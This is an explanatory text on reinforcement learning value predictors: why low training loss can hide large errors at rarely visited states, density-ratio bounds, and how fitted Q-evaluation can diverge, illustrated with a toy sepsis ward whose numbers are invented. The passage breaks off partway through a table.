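# How learned value predictors generalise to policies that visit rarely seen states

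## What does a value predictor estimate, and how is its error measured?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, a value predictor is a fitted function that estimates how much reward a decision rule will collect from a given situation onward. Engineers use value predictors to choose actions, compare decision rules, and judge a new rule before deploying it. The training data are finite and usually come from a different rule, such as the one followed by past clinicians, an older robot controller, or a recommender system already in service. A new rule may lead to situations that the old one seldom reached, where the predictor had little data to learn from. To measure its errors in those situations, we must first specify what the predictor estimates and how to average its errors.

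### States, actions, rewards and policies

Sepsis treatment is one example. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can collapse. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) models the treatment as one decision every four hours. The state is the patient's recorded condition at that moment, described by 20 numbers that cover vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. The action is one of 25 combinations of five vasopressor levels and five fluid levels. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, and in this task it is given only at the end of the stay. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$.

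The return is the sum of rewards from some step onward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

This example uses a simplified hospital ward, with invented numbers that have no clinical meaning. Every patient arrives in the state "low pressure". Vasopressors move the patient to "restored", from which 90% survive. Fluids move the patient to "overloaded", from which 50% survive. Survival earns a reward of 1 and death earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 1 because the stay is short. The clinicians whose records form the data gave vasopressors to 98% of patients. A proposed policy would give fluids to 80%. The two policies are identical after this first decision.

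The state value is the expected return from a state when policy $\pi$ makes all the decisions, and the action value is the same quantity after a specified first action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a].$$

"Restored" is worth 0.9 and "overloaded" 0.5 under either policy. "Low pressure" is worth 0.892 under the clinicians' policy and 0.58 under the proposed one, so a state has no value of its own until someone names the policy. The Bellman equation links each value to the values one step later:

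$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

where $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. For the proposed policy on arrival it reads 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The true value function satisfies this equation in every state. A fitted function generally does not, and the gap between its prediction and the expected reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next state is its Bellman error.

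### What the predictor is trained towards

Nobody observes $V^\pi(s)$ directly, so the predictor is trained on a substitute target. Monte Carlo training uses the observed return, so every step in the record of a patient who survived has a target of 1. Bootstrapping uses the observed reward plus the predictor's discounted current estimate for the next state, $r + \gamma f(s')$.

Monte Carlo training and bootstrapping can assign very different values to a state that is rare in the data. Suppose ten patients pass through the state "restored" and nine survive. The one who died was the only one transferred from another hospital. Monte Carlo training gives the transfer state a value of 0, which matches the data perfectly. Bootstrapping gives it 0.9, the value of "restored", because the transfer led to that state. If the state description captures everything that matters for the patient's future,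 0.9 is the better guess for the next transfer, although its training error on that one record is much larger.

Bootstrapping has a second attraction when the data come from another policy. An ordinary return in the clinicians' records estimates the clinicians' value, and it takes extra correction to make it speak for a different policy. A bootstrapped target for the action value is

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,f(s',a').$$

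The reward $r$ and next state $s'$ come from the recorded data, and the policy being evaluated is used only to choose the next action. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) repeats this regression, recomputing the targets each round. Because the targets include the predictor's own estimates, it is trained partly on its own errors, which can make training unstable.

### Estimating a policy's value without running it

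Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the target policy, from data produced by another, the behaviour policy. It is usually used because collecting new data can be expensive, slow or dangerous (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021, *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*). Most reinforcement learning in healthcare, for example, relies on historical records because unsafe exploration is unacceptable (Zhao, 2026, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*). *DeepEN* (2025) is a system that plans tube feeding in intensive care, so its environment consists of real patients.

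The records contain outcomes only for the treatments that doctors gave, as Pei and colleagues stress, so they do not show what another dose would have done to the same patient. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly treats off-policy evaluation as estimation under a distribution shift, with no data from the target policy.

Fu and colleagues could check their estimates because their tasks were simulations. They ran every target policy for at least 1,000 episodes and took the average return as ground truth. They then scored each method by its absolute error, by how well it ranked the policies, and by how much reward one would lose by relying on its top choices. A method can have a large absolute error and still rank the policies perfectly if it overestimates all of them by the same large amount.

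A hospital has no such ground truth before it acts. *DeepEN* converts its value estimates into estimates of clinical outcomes using a calibration curve fitted to outcomes under the clinicians' own policy. This is sensible, but the curve is based on states that the clinicians' decisions led to. Using it to evaluate a new feeding policy assumes that it also holds in the states that policy would lead to.

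### Which states a policy visits

A visitation distribution records how often a policy reaches each state. The discounted version gives later steps less weight:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights sum to one. For short episodes without discounting, the share of steps spent in each state can be used instead. The distribution can also be defined over state-action pairs. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the density ratio, which is the target policy's distribution divided by the behaviour policy's, to rewrite the target policy's value as an average over the logged data. On the toy ward, at the second decision, 98% of the clinicians' patients are "restored" and 2% are "overloaded". Under the proposed policy the shares are 20% and 80%, so the density ratio for "overloaded"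 is 40.

Why this distribution matters follows from an identity that *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) states as a lemma. Write $J(\pi)$ for the policy's expected return from the start, scaled by $(1-\gamma)$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the same quantity read off the predictor $f$. Then

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s',a')]\big],$$

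with $a'$ drawn from $\pi$. The predictions at successive steps cancel along the policy's path, which leaves the first prediction on one side and the rewards on the other. So the mistake about the policy as a whole is its average Bellman error over the states and actions that the target policy visits. The behaviour policy does not appear in the formula.

A predictor that returns 0.9 everywhere on the toy ward is consistent from one step to the next except in the "overloaded" state, where it is 0.4 too high. The proposed policy sends 80% of patients to that state, so the predictor overestimates the policy's value when a patient arrives by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 (0.9 instead of 0.58).

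### Training loss, held-out error and target error

With $b$ for the behaviour policy and $y$ for whichever training target is in use, the three measures are as follows. Training loss is the average over the $n$ records in the fit:

$$L_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(s_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

Held-out error is the expected value of the same quantity on fresh records from the same source:

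$$L_{\text{held}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^b}\big[(f(s)-y)^2\big].$$

Target error compares the prediction with the true value, over the states that the target policy visits:

$$L_{\text{target}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[(f(s)-V^\pi(s))^2\big].$$

A large gap between training loss and held-out error is a sign of overfitting. Target error differs from held-out error both in what the predictions are compared with and in which states they are tested on.

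Measuring a value predictor's error against observed returns instead of true values is often harmless. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) shows that both squared errors are minimised by the same predictor, provided the returns come from the policy being evaluated and both errors weight states the same way. The two errors differ only by the variance of the returns, which no predictor can remove.

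Error against bootstrapped targets is a less reliable measure of accuracy, because $y$ then contains the predictor's own output. In a task whose only reward comes at the end, a predictor that returns the same number everywhere has zero error against its own undiscounted targets at every step but the last, even if that number is wrong. Relatedly, Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that choosing a function class that contains the true value function is often not enough to learn it, and that this difficulty extends to evaluation and testing.

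The change of states causes problems even when predictions are checked against exact values. At the second decision on the toy ward, a flat predictor returns 0.9 in both states, while a graded predictor returns 0.8 for "restored" and the correct 0.5 for "overloaded".

| Mean squared error against true values | Flat predictor | Graded predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by the clinicians' visits | 0.0032 | 0.0098 |
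| Weighted by the proposed policy's visits | 0.128 | 0.002 |
| Both states weighted equally | 0.08 | 0.005 |

The flat predictor's error is one third of the other predictor's in a held-out test on the clinicians' patients, but 64 times the other's for the proposed policy.

The flat predictor's score would not look suspicious either. Its expected held-out error against actual outcomes is 0.0964, compared with 0.0932 for a perfect predictor. With 500 held-out patients, the score has a standard error of about 0.011, more than three times that gap. More patients from the same ward would make the estimate more precise, but the expected error would still be 0.0964. A hospital with a million records could find the mistake by examining its 20,000 overloaded patients separately, but the wrong predictor would still score better on the overall average. If the clinicians had never given fluids, the hospital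 would have no patients to examine.

Zhao makes the same distinction in clinical terms, between predictive generalization, which is accuracy in a new population, and policy generalization, which is accuracy in the states that patients reach once the new policy has changed their treatment. Policy generalization is harder to establish. If doctors at a second hospital treat patients much as doctors at the first did, even careful validation there mainly tests predictive generalization.

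### Every average error favours some states

Target error is only one way to weight errors across states. Patterson and colleagues write the value error with a free weight $d(s)$ on each state and say that the choice of $d$ is subjective. Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy may care only about the states where episodes begin, since the values there give the expected return. Someone who wants many predictions for many uses may prefer accuracy across a wide range of states. Rare catastrophic states may deserve far more weight than their frequency gives them. Patterson and colleagues also separate the weighting used to evaluate a predictor from the weighting used to fit it, since the best weighting for fitting may differ from the one used for evaluation.

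The choice matters even when the target policy is fixed. A predictor that returns 0.7 for "restored" and 0.55 for "overloaded" is wrong in both states, yet 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.55 is 0.58, the exact value of the proposed policy on arrival. The errors therefore don't affect a yes-or-no decision about that policy, but a doctor who used the predictor to compare two patients' prospects would see a difference of 15 percentage points when the real one is 40. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* makes the broader point that a single value error does not determine the whole action-value function.

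Often nobody deliberately chooses how to weight the states. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) examine the common practice of scoring a predictor against returns from a buffer of recent experience, which covers only the situations the system happened to meet. They also question whether low error makes a prediction useful. In a simulated 30 × 30 pen in Minecraft, they trained two predictors of whether an agent could touch a wall. One used features of the camera image. The other had a single constant input and could detect a wall only once the agent was touching it. Over 250,000 steps, the second accumulated less error on a standard running measure related to the Bellman error, although it was useless for anticipating contact. A meaningful error figure therefore requires the right weighting, but even that may not be enough.

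### Two meanings of "test error"

Papers use "test error" for both held-out error and target error, which hides the difference between them. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes a translation system trained on United Nations documents. In one case the developers test it on other UN documents, and in another they test it on requests from ordinary users, whose language differs. Arjovsky calls the first in-distribution generalization and the second out-of-distribution generalization, but uses "test" for both.

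In reinforcement learning the ambiguity is easier to miss, because the same patients, robot or game may supply both kinds of data. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) considers a student policy that imitates an expert. It uses "testing data" to mean the states the student reaches, so error on that data corresponds to target error. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses "evaluation" in both senses. Its "evaluation distribution" is the distribution the policy under study would induce, while its "heldout evaluation dataset" comes from the behaviour policy.

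## Why can a low training loss hide large errors in rarely seen states?

Training loss is an average over records, so a state affects it only in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. An error in a state that makes up 1% of the records adds 1% of its size to the training loss. If the target policy spends half its time in that state, the same error adds half its size to the average error under that policy.

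### The density-ratio bound

Suppose state A makes up 99% of the training distribution and state B the other 1%, while the target policy spends half its time in each. If a predictor is exactly right at A and wrong by 1 at B, its mean squared error is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 under the training distribution and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the target policy.

For a general bound, let $\ell(s)$ be any non-negative error at state $s$, such as $(f(s)-V^\pi(s))^2$. Multiplying and dividing by the training distribution $d^b$ gives

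$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\ell(s) = \sum_s \frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^b(s)}\,d^b(s)\,\ell(s) \;\le\; C\sum_s d^b(s)\,\ell(s), \qquad C=\max_s \frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^b(s)}.$$

The target error is therefore at most the largest density ratio times the average error under the training distribution. The ratios here are about 0.5 at A and 50 at B, so if the average training error is 0.01, the target error is at most 0.5, and this predictor reaches that limit.

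A predictor that is wrong by 1 at A and right at B, by contrast, has an error of 0.99 in training and only 0.5 under the target policy. But we can only use a constant smaller than $C$ if we know something about where the errors are. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that the largest ratio is the smallest constant that works for every pattern of errors, because all the error could be where the ratio is largest.

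The bound also limits the error in a policy's expected return from the start. That error is the average Bellman error over the states and actions the policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. Its size is therefore at most $\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$ times the root-mean-square Bellman error on the training distribution, where $C$ is now the largest ratio over states and actions. Jiang and Xie use this step to show that the number of records needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C$. If $C$ is 50, the guarantee requires 50 times as many records as it would if the target policy had collected them. The result assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that the function class contains the exact bootstrapped target of each of its members.

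Theorists call $C$ the concentrability coefficient. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier analyses needed a limit on the ratio for every possible policy, which requires data on every state and action. Newer analyses need this limit only for the policy of interest.

If the target policy visits even one state or action that the training distribution lacks, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no limit. This is common when actions are continuous, such as the torque of a motor. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) shows that if the data come from a policy with Gaussian noise in its actions, the ratio is infinite for every deterministic policy. The data almost never contain the exact torque such a policy would choose, although they may contain thousands of nearly identical ones.

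The data can therefore sometimes limit the target error even when the ratio is infinite. Jiang and Xie show that a predictor built from a few features needs data only on the features that the target policy's states activate. Suppose the prediction is one fitted number times a feature that equals 1 at A and 2 at B, and that the true values follow the same rule. Any error at B is then twice the error at A, and the squared error is four times as large. Under the half-and-half policy, the target error is 2.5 times the squared error at A, even if B never occurs in the data. This result depends on the assumption that B is worth twice as much as A, which data without B cannot test.

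A rare opening sequence can also affect many later predictions. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that approximate a weighted mixture of many possible environments. To prove its lower bound, the paper changes the predictions only after an opening that is rare in the mixture but certain in one environment. If the opening has a probability of 1% in the mixture, changing 100 later predictions adds at most 1 bit to the average error across the mixture, but adds 50 to the total squared error in the environment where the opening is certain.

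### Three causes of error at a rare state

A predictor can be wrong at B for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The data may not contain B at all. In 100 independent draws, the probability of missing it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If it is missing, the training loss can be zero while the average error under the training distribution is 0.01. About 300 draws are needed to bring the probability of missing B below 5%. Successive steps of one episode are not independent, so the same number of recorded steps may be more likely to miss B.

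Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent can perform well in training but poorly from places it has hardly visited. Their agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to a goal and keeps a separate value for every square and move, so errors cannot spread through shared parameters. It always starts in one corner during training and in another during the test. One version explores by making occasional random moves, while a second favours moves it has seldom tried. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the second version reliably found the best route, while the first did much worse and varied widely between runs.

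The second cause is noise. Nearly three quarters of datasets with 100 draws contain B at most once. Suppose half of the patients who reach B survive. A single record then shows a return of 0 or 1, and a predictor that reproduces it has no training loss at B but is wrong by 0.5. A larger dataset of $n$ records has about $0.01n$ at B, and the average of their returns has an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2/(0.01n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of returns at B. This contributes about $\sigma^2/n$ to the error under the training distribution and, because the density ratio at B is 50, about $50\sigma^2/n$ to the target error.

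Shared parameters can cause an error that persists even with unlimited data. Let the true values be 0 at A and 1 at B, and let the predictor be a single number for both states. The least-squares prediction is 0.01, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0099 in training and 0.49 under the target policy. Predicting 0.5 would reduce the target error to 0.25 but raise the training error to 0.25. A neural network is far more flexible, but when its parameters cannot fit every state, training still favours accuracy in the common states.

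More data from the same policy will eventually fix the errors caused by missing data and noise, provided the policy sometimes reaches B, but it leaves the compromise between A and B unchanged. A separate parameter for B removes the compromise, but the prediction for B then depends entirely on B's few noisy records. Giving those records more weight is another option, but it has its own drawbacks and doesn't help if B has no records.

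These causes resemble those listed in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019), which uses the term "extrapolation error" for errors that arise from a mismatch between the data and the states and actions the current policy visits. The error enters when a bootstrapped target includes the predicted value of an action that the data seldom or never contain. The listed causes are absent data, model bias and training mismatch. Absent data is the case of a missing B. Training mismatch means that the loss weights each record by its frequency in the data, so a shared predictor favours A. Model bias means that a finite dataset gives the wrong frequencies for what happens next, whatever the choice of function class. This sampling noise disappears when each action has only one possible result.

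Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy to choose actions its value predictor rates highly. In the most informative of three experiments, two agents learned with the same algorithm from the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Estimates were also unstable for an agent trained on a large, deliberately varied dataset and for one trained on an expert's data.

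Neither the algorithm nor the amount of data can explain the gap between the two agents, so the mismatch is the likely cause. Bootstrapping and the policy's tendency to choose overrated actions probably enlarged the errors too, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the three causes.

### What fills the gap at unseen states

A predictor returns a number for B even if B never occurs in the data. In a table of values, that number is whatever the programmer entered at the start. In a neural network it depends on the function class, the features and the optimiser, because training at A also changes the prediction at B. With a small step size $\alpha$, a gradient step on half the squared error at input $x$ changes the prediction at another input $x'$ by approximately

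$$-\alpha\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x')=\langle \nabla_\theta f(x), \nabla_\theta f(x')\rangle.$$

The neural tangent kernel $K$ measures how similarly the predicted values of states A and B respond to a change in the parameters $\theta$. If $K$ is large and positive, raising the predicted value of A also raises that of B, even if their true values differ.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) illustrates this with a small regression. The true function is the distance from the centre of a square, times a scale factor, and the training points all lie within a circle of radius 0.5. The network uses ReLU units, which make it piecewise linear, and such networks tend to extrapolate linearly beyond their data. The paper reports severe overestimates outside the circle. Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's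 internal signals, reduced them but did not remove them. When the targets were also multiplied by 100, predictions outside the circle fell relative to those inside, and the gradients in the two regions became less similar.

Changing the scale altered the predictions in the unseen region without adding any information about it. The lower predictions weren't necessarily better. The true function keeps rising with distance, so a value near zero far from the data is cautious but inaccurate. Cautious predictions can be useful when a policy searches for the highest predicted value. In a standard Hopper dataset, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum possible size, while the actions that a fitted predictor rated highest averaged 95%, or 94% with layer normalisation.

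Errors also depend on distance from the training data. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) analyses an idealised two-layer network of infinite width. It finds that errors stay limited at points between or near the training points, but that this limit no longer holds farther away.

Networks that take images or text as input often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions tended to move towards a constant, close to the single prediction that best fits the training data as a whole. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determined more of the output. Kang and colleagues also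 found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

None of these networks predicted long-term value, although some predicted the reward for naming an object or declining to answer. If the pattern carries over to a value predictor trained with squared error, the predictor will assign an unfamiliar state roughly the average training value. In the two-state example, B would get a value close to A's. This is harmless if B is an ordinary state that happens to be missing from the data, but serious if B is rare because the behaviour policy avoided it as dangerous.

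Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, observed something similar in a driving simulator. During training, the other vehicles at a roundabout were either all cars or all bicycles. The test mixed the two, so the vehicle types were familiar but the combinations were new. The value predictor was trained with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data. It gave mixed traffic about the same values as familiar traffic, regardless of the return the car then received. More data from the training simulator would not have helped, because that simulator never produced mixed traffic.

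### Higher value loss with better generalisation

A low value loss can also accompany poor results when the new states come from a new environment. Procgen is a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained six agents per game on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. They used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value predictor together. After 25 million steps in Plunder and Maze, the agents trained on more levels scored higher on the full range of levels but also had a higher value loss.

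Raileanu and Fergus attribute this to the policy and the value predictor sharing a network. In the game Ninja, two levels can begin with scenes that differ only in their backgrounds and call for the same move. A trained agent takes 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. The reward of 10 comes at the end, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening states are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. The opening scenes contain no relevant sign of this difference, but the network can learn to associate a black background with the shorter level. This lowers the value loss on the training levels, but it also makes the shared features depend on details that can mislead the policy on other levels.

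Two further results support this explanation. In one Ninja level, the values predicted by the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly towards the end of the episode, as if it had memorised the episode's length, while those predicted by the agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Raileanu and Fergus also built an agent with separate networks for the policy and the value. When trained on 200 levels, it predicted values accurately, and its test scores averaged 162% of PPO's across the 16 games.

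The higher loss does not mean that the value predictor itself generalised better, because the loss was measured on the training levels and the test score measures the policy's performance. The number of levels also changed how hard the fitting task was. With 25 million steps in total, an agent gets about 125,000 steps per level when there are 200 levels, but only 2,500 when there are 10,000.

Some evidence suggests that training on more levels makes the value predictor worse. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) measured how well an update that improves the value at one state agrees with the updates needed at others. In agents with a separate value network, agreement fell as the number of levels rose to 200, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. The measure is indirect because it compares gradients with each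 other rather than predictions with true values. Holding the value estimates down improved both training and test scores on average, which is relevant to fitting value predictors when data are scarce.

Later measurements partly support the shared-network explanation. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that after the policy and value networks were separated, the value network's features carried 35% more information about which level the agent was in, while the policy's features carried 20% less. But they also point to studies in which adding value information to the policy's features improved generalisation, so a high value loss is no more reliable a sign of good generalisation than a low one.

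### Replacing the largest ratio with a probability

The density-ratio bound gives no useful limit on the error for a policy that visits a state absent from the training data once in a thousand episodes, even if that state can barely affect the average return. Suwandi's theorem avoids this problem by counting how often the policy reaches such states. The theorem concerns a learned model of the environment, which predicts what follows each action, and the value a policy appears to have in that model, so it does not apply directly to a fitted value function.

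The return of an episode lies between 0 and 1. Let $\eta$ be the model's average excess prediction error over an episode of the behaviour policy, measured in bits. It is zero if the model is exactly right wherever that policy goes. Choose a threshold $c$ of at least 1, and call a history and its next action poorly covered if the target policy reaches them more than $c$ times as often as the behaviour policy does. If $\delta(c)$ is the probability that an episode of the target policy ever enters a poorly covered branch, then

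$$|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi| \;\le\; \delta(c) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

The proof uses a hybrid that follows the true environment until the first poorly covered step and the learned model from then on. The hybrid differs from the true environment only in episodes that reach such a step, and these episodes contribute the $\delta(c)$ term. It differs from the learned model only at well-covered steps, where the target policy magnifies the training error by a factor of at most $c$. Pinsker's inequality converts that error into the square-root term.

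Suppose a policy follows the data except that it sends 1% of episodes to a state that never appears in the data. The largest ratio is then infinite, but with $c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, the theorem still limits the value error to 0.01 + 0.006, or about 0.016.

The gain is smaller when the target policy often visits rare states. Let the first action of a one-step episode lead to A or B, with the same frequencies as before. The model is right about A, but it predicts a 50% chance of a return of 1 from B, where the true return is always 0. This error is 1 bit in 1% of training episodes, so $\eta$ is 0.01. The target policy reaches B half the time, so the value error under that policy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With $c = 50$, no branch is poorly covered, and the theorem gives a limit of about 0.42. Any smaller $c$ makes B poorly covered and raises the limit above 0.5.

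Both terms are needed. If the target policy takes an untried action with probability $q$, and the model predicts a return of 0 when the true return is 1, the value error is exactly $q$ even though $\eta$ is zero. Suwandi also describes a behaviour policy that always takes a safe action worth 0.5, while an untried alternative is worth 0.9. A model that is perfect on the data may predict 0.1 for the alternative, and a planner using that model would then choose the safe action and get 0.4 less per episode than the alternative would give.

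Using the theorem requires values for $\delta(c)$ and $\eta$, and Suwandi does not claim that an arbitrary finite dataset can supply them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a similar problem with the largest ratio. When the policy of interest is the unknown optimal policy, analysts cannot compute the ratio exactly from data and use approximate diagnostics instead.

The probability $\delta(c)$ is the easier of the two to estimate if the log includes the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each action it took. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio for a full history, leaving a product of known action probabilities. An analyst can then estimate $\delta(c)$ by reweighting the logged episodes that stay well covered, with no weight above $c$. A recommender system that randomises its choices can log these probabilities, but a hospital usually cannot,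 because no one knows how likely a doctor was to choose another dose.

Estimating $\eta$ is harder. A held-out test measures the model's total prediction error, which includes randomness that no model could predict. The test can also miss the rare branch. In the example above, 100 held-out episodes would not include B with probability 0.37. If that happens and outcomes at A are certain, the estimate of $\eta$ and the calculated limit at $c = 50$ would both be zero, while the true value error is 0.25.

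Long episodes create a further difficulty because the theorem compares full histories, not states. If the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random and the target policy always picks the first, the ratio doubles at every step and exceeds one million after 20 steps. If $c$ is below that ratio, every episode of the target policy enters a poorly covered branch, and if $c$ is above it, keeping the value error within 0.1 requires $\eta$ to be below about 0.00000003 bits. Jiang and Xie describe a task of this kind in which every action leads back to the same state, so the ratio over states and actions is only 2 and a moderately large dataset is enough to evaluate any policy.

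## Why do errors grow when a predictor learns from its own estimates?

When a predictor learns from observed returns, an error at one state can reach other states only through shared parameters. With bootstrapping, each state's target includes the prediction for the next state, so an error at a rarely seen state also enters the targets of all the states that lead to it. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) repeats this step many times. The inherited errors shrink with every round in some tasks but grow exponentially in others, even though the predictor can represent the true values exactly and the data include every state that the target policy visits.

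### The FQE algorithm

FQE takes $n$ records, each with a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$, a reward $r_i$ and a next state $s'_i$. It also takes a target policy $\pi$ and a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as all neural networks of a given size.

1. Start with a predictor $Q_0$, often zero everywhere.
2. For each record, compute the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s'_i)\,Q_k(s'_i,a')$.
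3. Hold the targets fixed and fit the next predictor to them by least squares:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(s_i,a_i)\big)^2.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ rounds.
5. Average $Q_K$ over the starting states and the actions that $\pi$ takes there. The result is the estimate of the policy's value.

Each round of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is an ordinary regression, so standard supervised-learning software can do the fitting. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) gives this as a large part of why FQE remains widely used.

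On the toy hospital ward, two rounds are enough if the predictor stores a separate number for each state and action and there are plenty of records. In the first round, the predictor learns the survival rates of "restored" and "overloaded" patients. In the second, these rates become the targets for the first decision, which gives the correct value of 0.58 for the proposed policy.

Longer tasks need more rounds. If every regression were exact, each round would multiply the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 460 rounds to reduce the error to 1% of its starting size. An error that grew by 1% per round would be about 97 times its starting size after 460 rounds.

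### A two-state example that diverges

The earlier predictor with a single fitted number $w$ predicts $w$ at state A and $2w$ at state B. State A always leads to B, and B leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is zero, which the predictor matches exactly when $w = 0$. If the targets were observed returns, they would all be zero, and one regression would find $w = 0$ from any mixture of the two states.

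FQE behaves differently if it starts from any other $w$. The next state is always B, so the target is $2\gamma w$ for both states. If a share $p$ of the records comes from A, the regression chooses the $w'$ that minimises

$$p\,(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (1-p)\,(2w' - 2\gamma w)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w' = \gamma\,\frac{4-2p}{4-3p}\;w.$$

Fitting records from B moves $2w'$ towards $2\gamma w$, which shrinks $w$ slightly. Fitting records from A moves $w'$ towards $2\gamma w$, which nearly doubles $w$. Whether $w$ grows or shrinks overall depends on how many records come from each state.

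| Share of records from A | Factor per round at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Error after ten rounds, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 67 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 357 |

The error grows when $p$ exceeds $4(1-\gamma)/(3-2\gamma)$. This threshold falls from about 33% at $\gamma = 0.9$ to about 4% at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a smaller mismatch is enough to make the error grow in tasks with a longer horizon.

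Poor coverage does not explain the failure. An episode that starts in A spends one step there and the rest in B, so the discounted visitation shares are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. With $p = 0.5$, the largest density ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, yet the error grows by 8% per round. The density-ratio bound still holds, but it does not prevent this growth because the error on the training distribution grows too.

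The training loss can also fail to show the problem at all. At $p = 1$, every regression fits its targets perfectly, so in each round the loss is zero while the error rises by 80%.

### Regression and the Bellman update shrink different errors

Each FQE round has two steps. The Bellman update replaces each prediction with the expected reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. A regression then finds the function closest to these targets that the predictor can represent. Van der Laan and Kallus trace the instability to the two steps being well behaved in different norms, or measures of overall error size. The Bellman update shrinks the largest error over all states to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Least-squares fits to two sets of targets are never farther apart than the targets themselves, provided that the distance weights states by their frequency in the data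 and the function class is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). Each step may increase the error as measured in the other's norm.

One round of the example with $p = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 1$ makes this concrete:

| | Error at A | Error at B | Largest error | Root-mean-square error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
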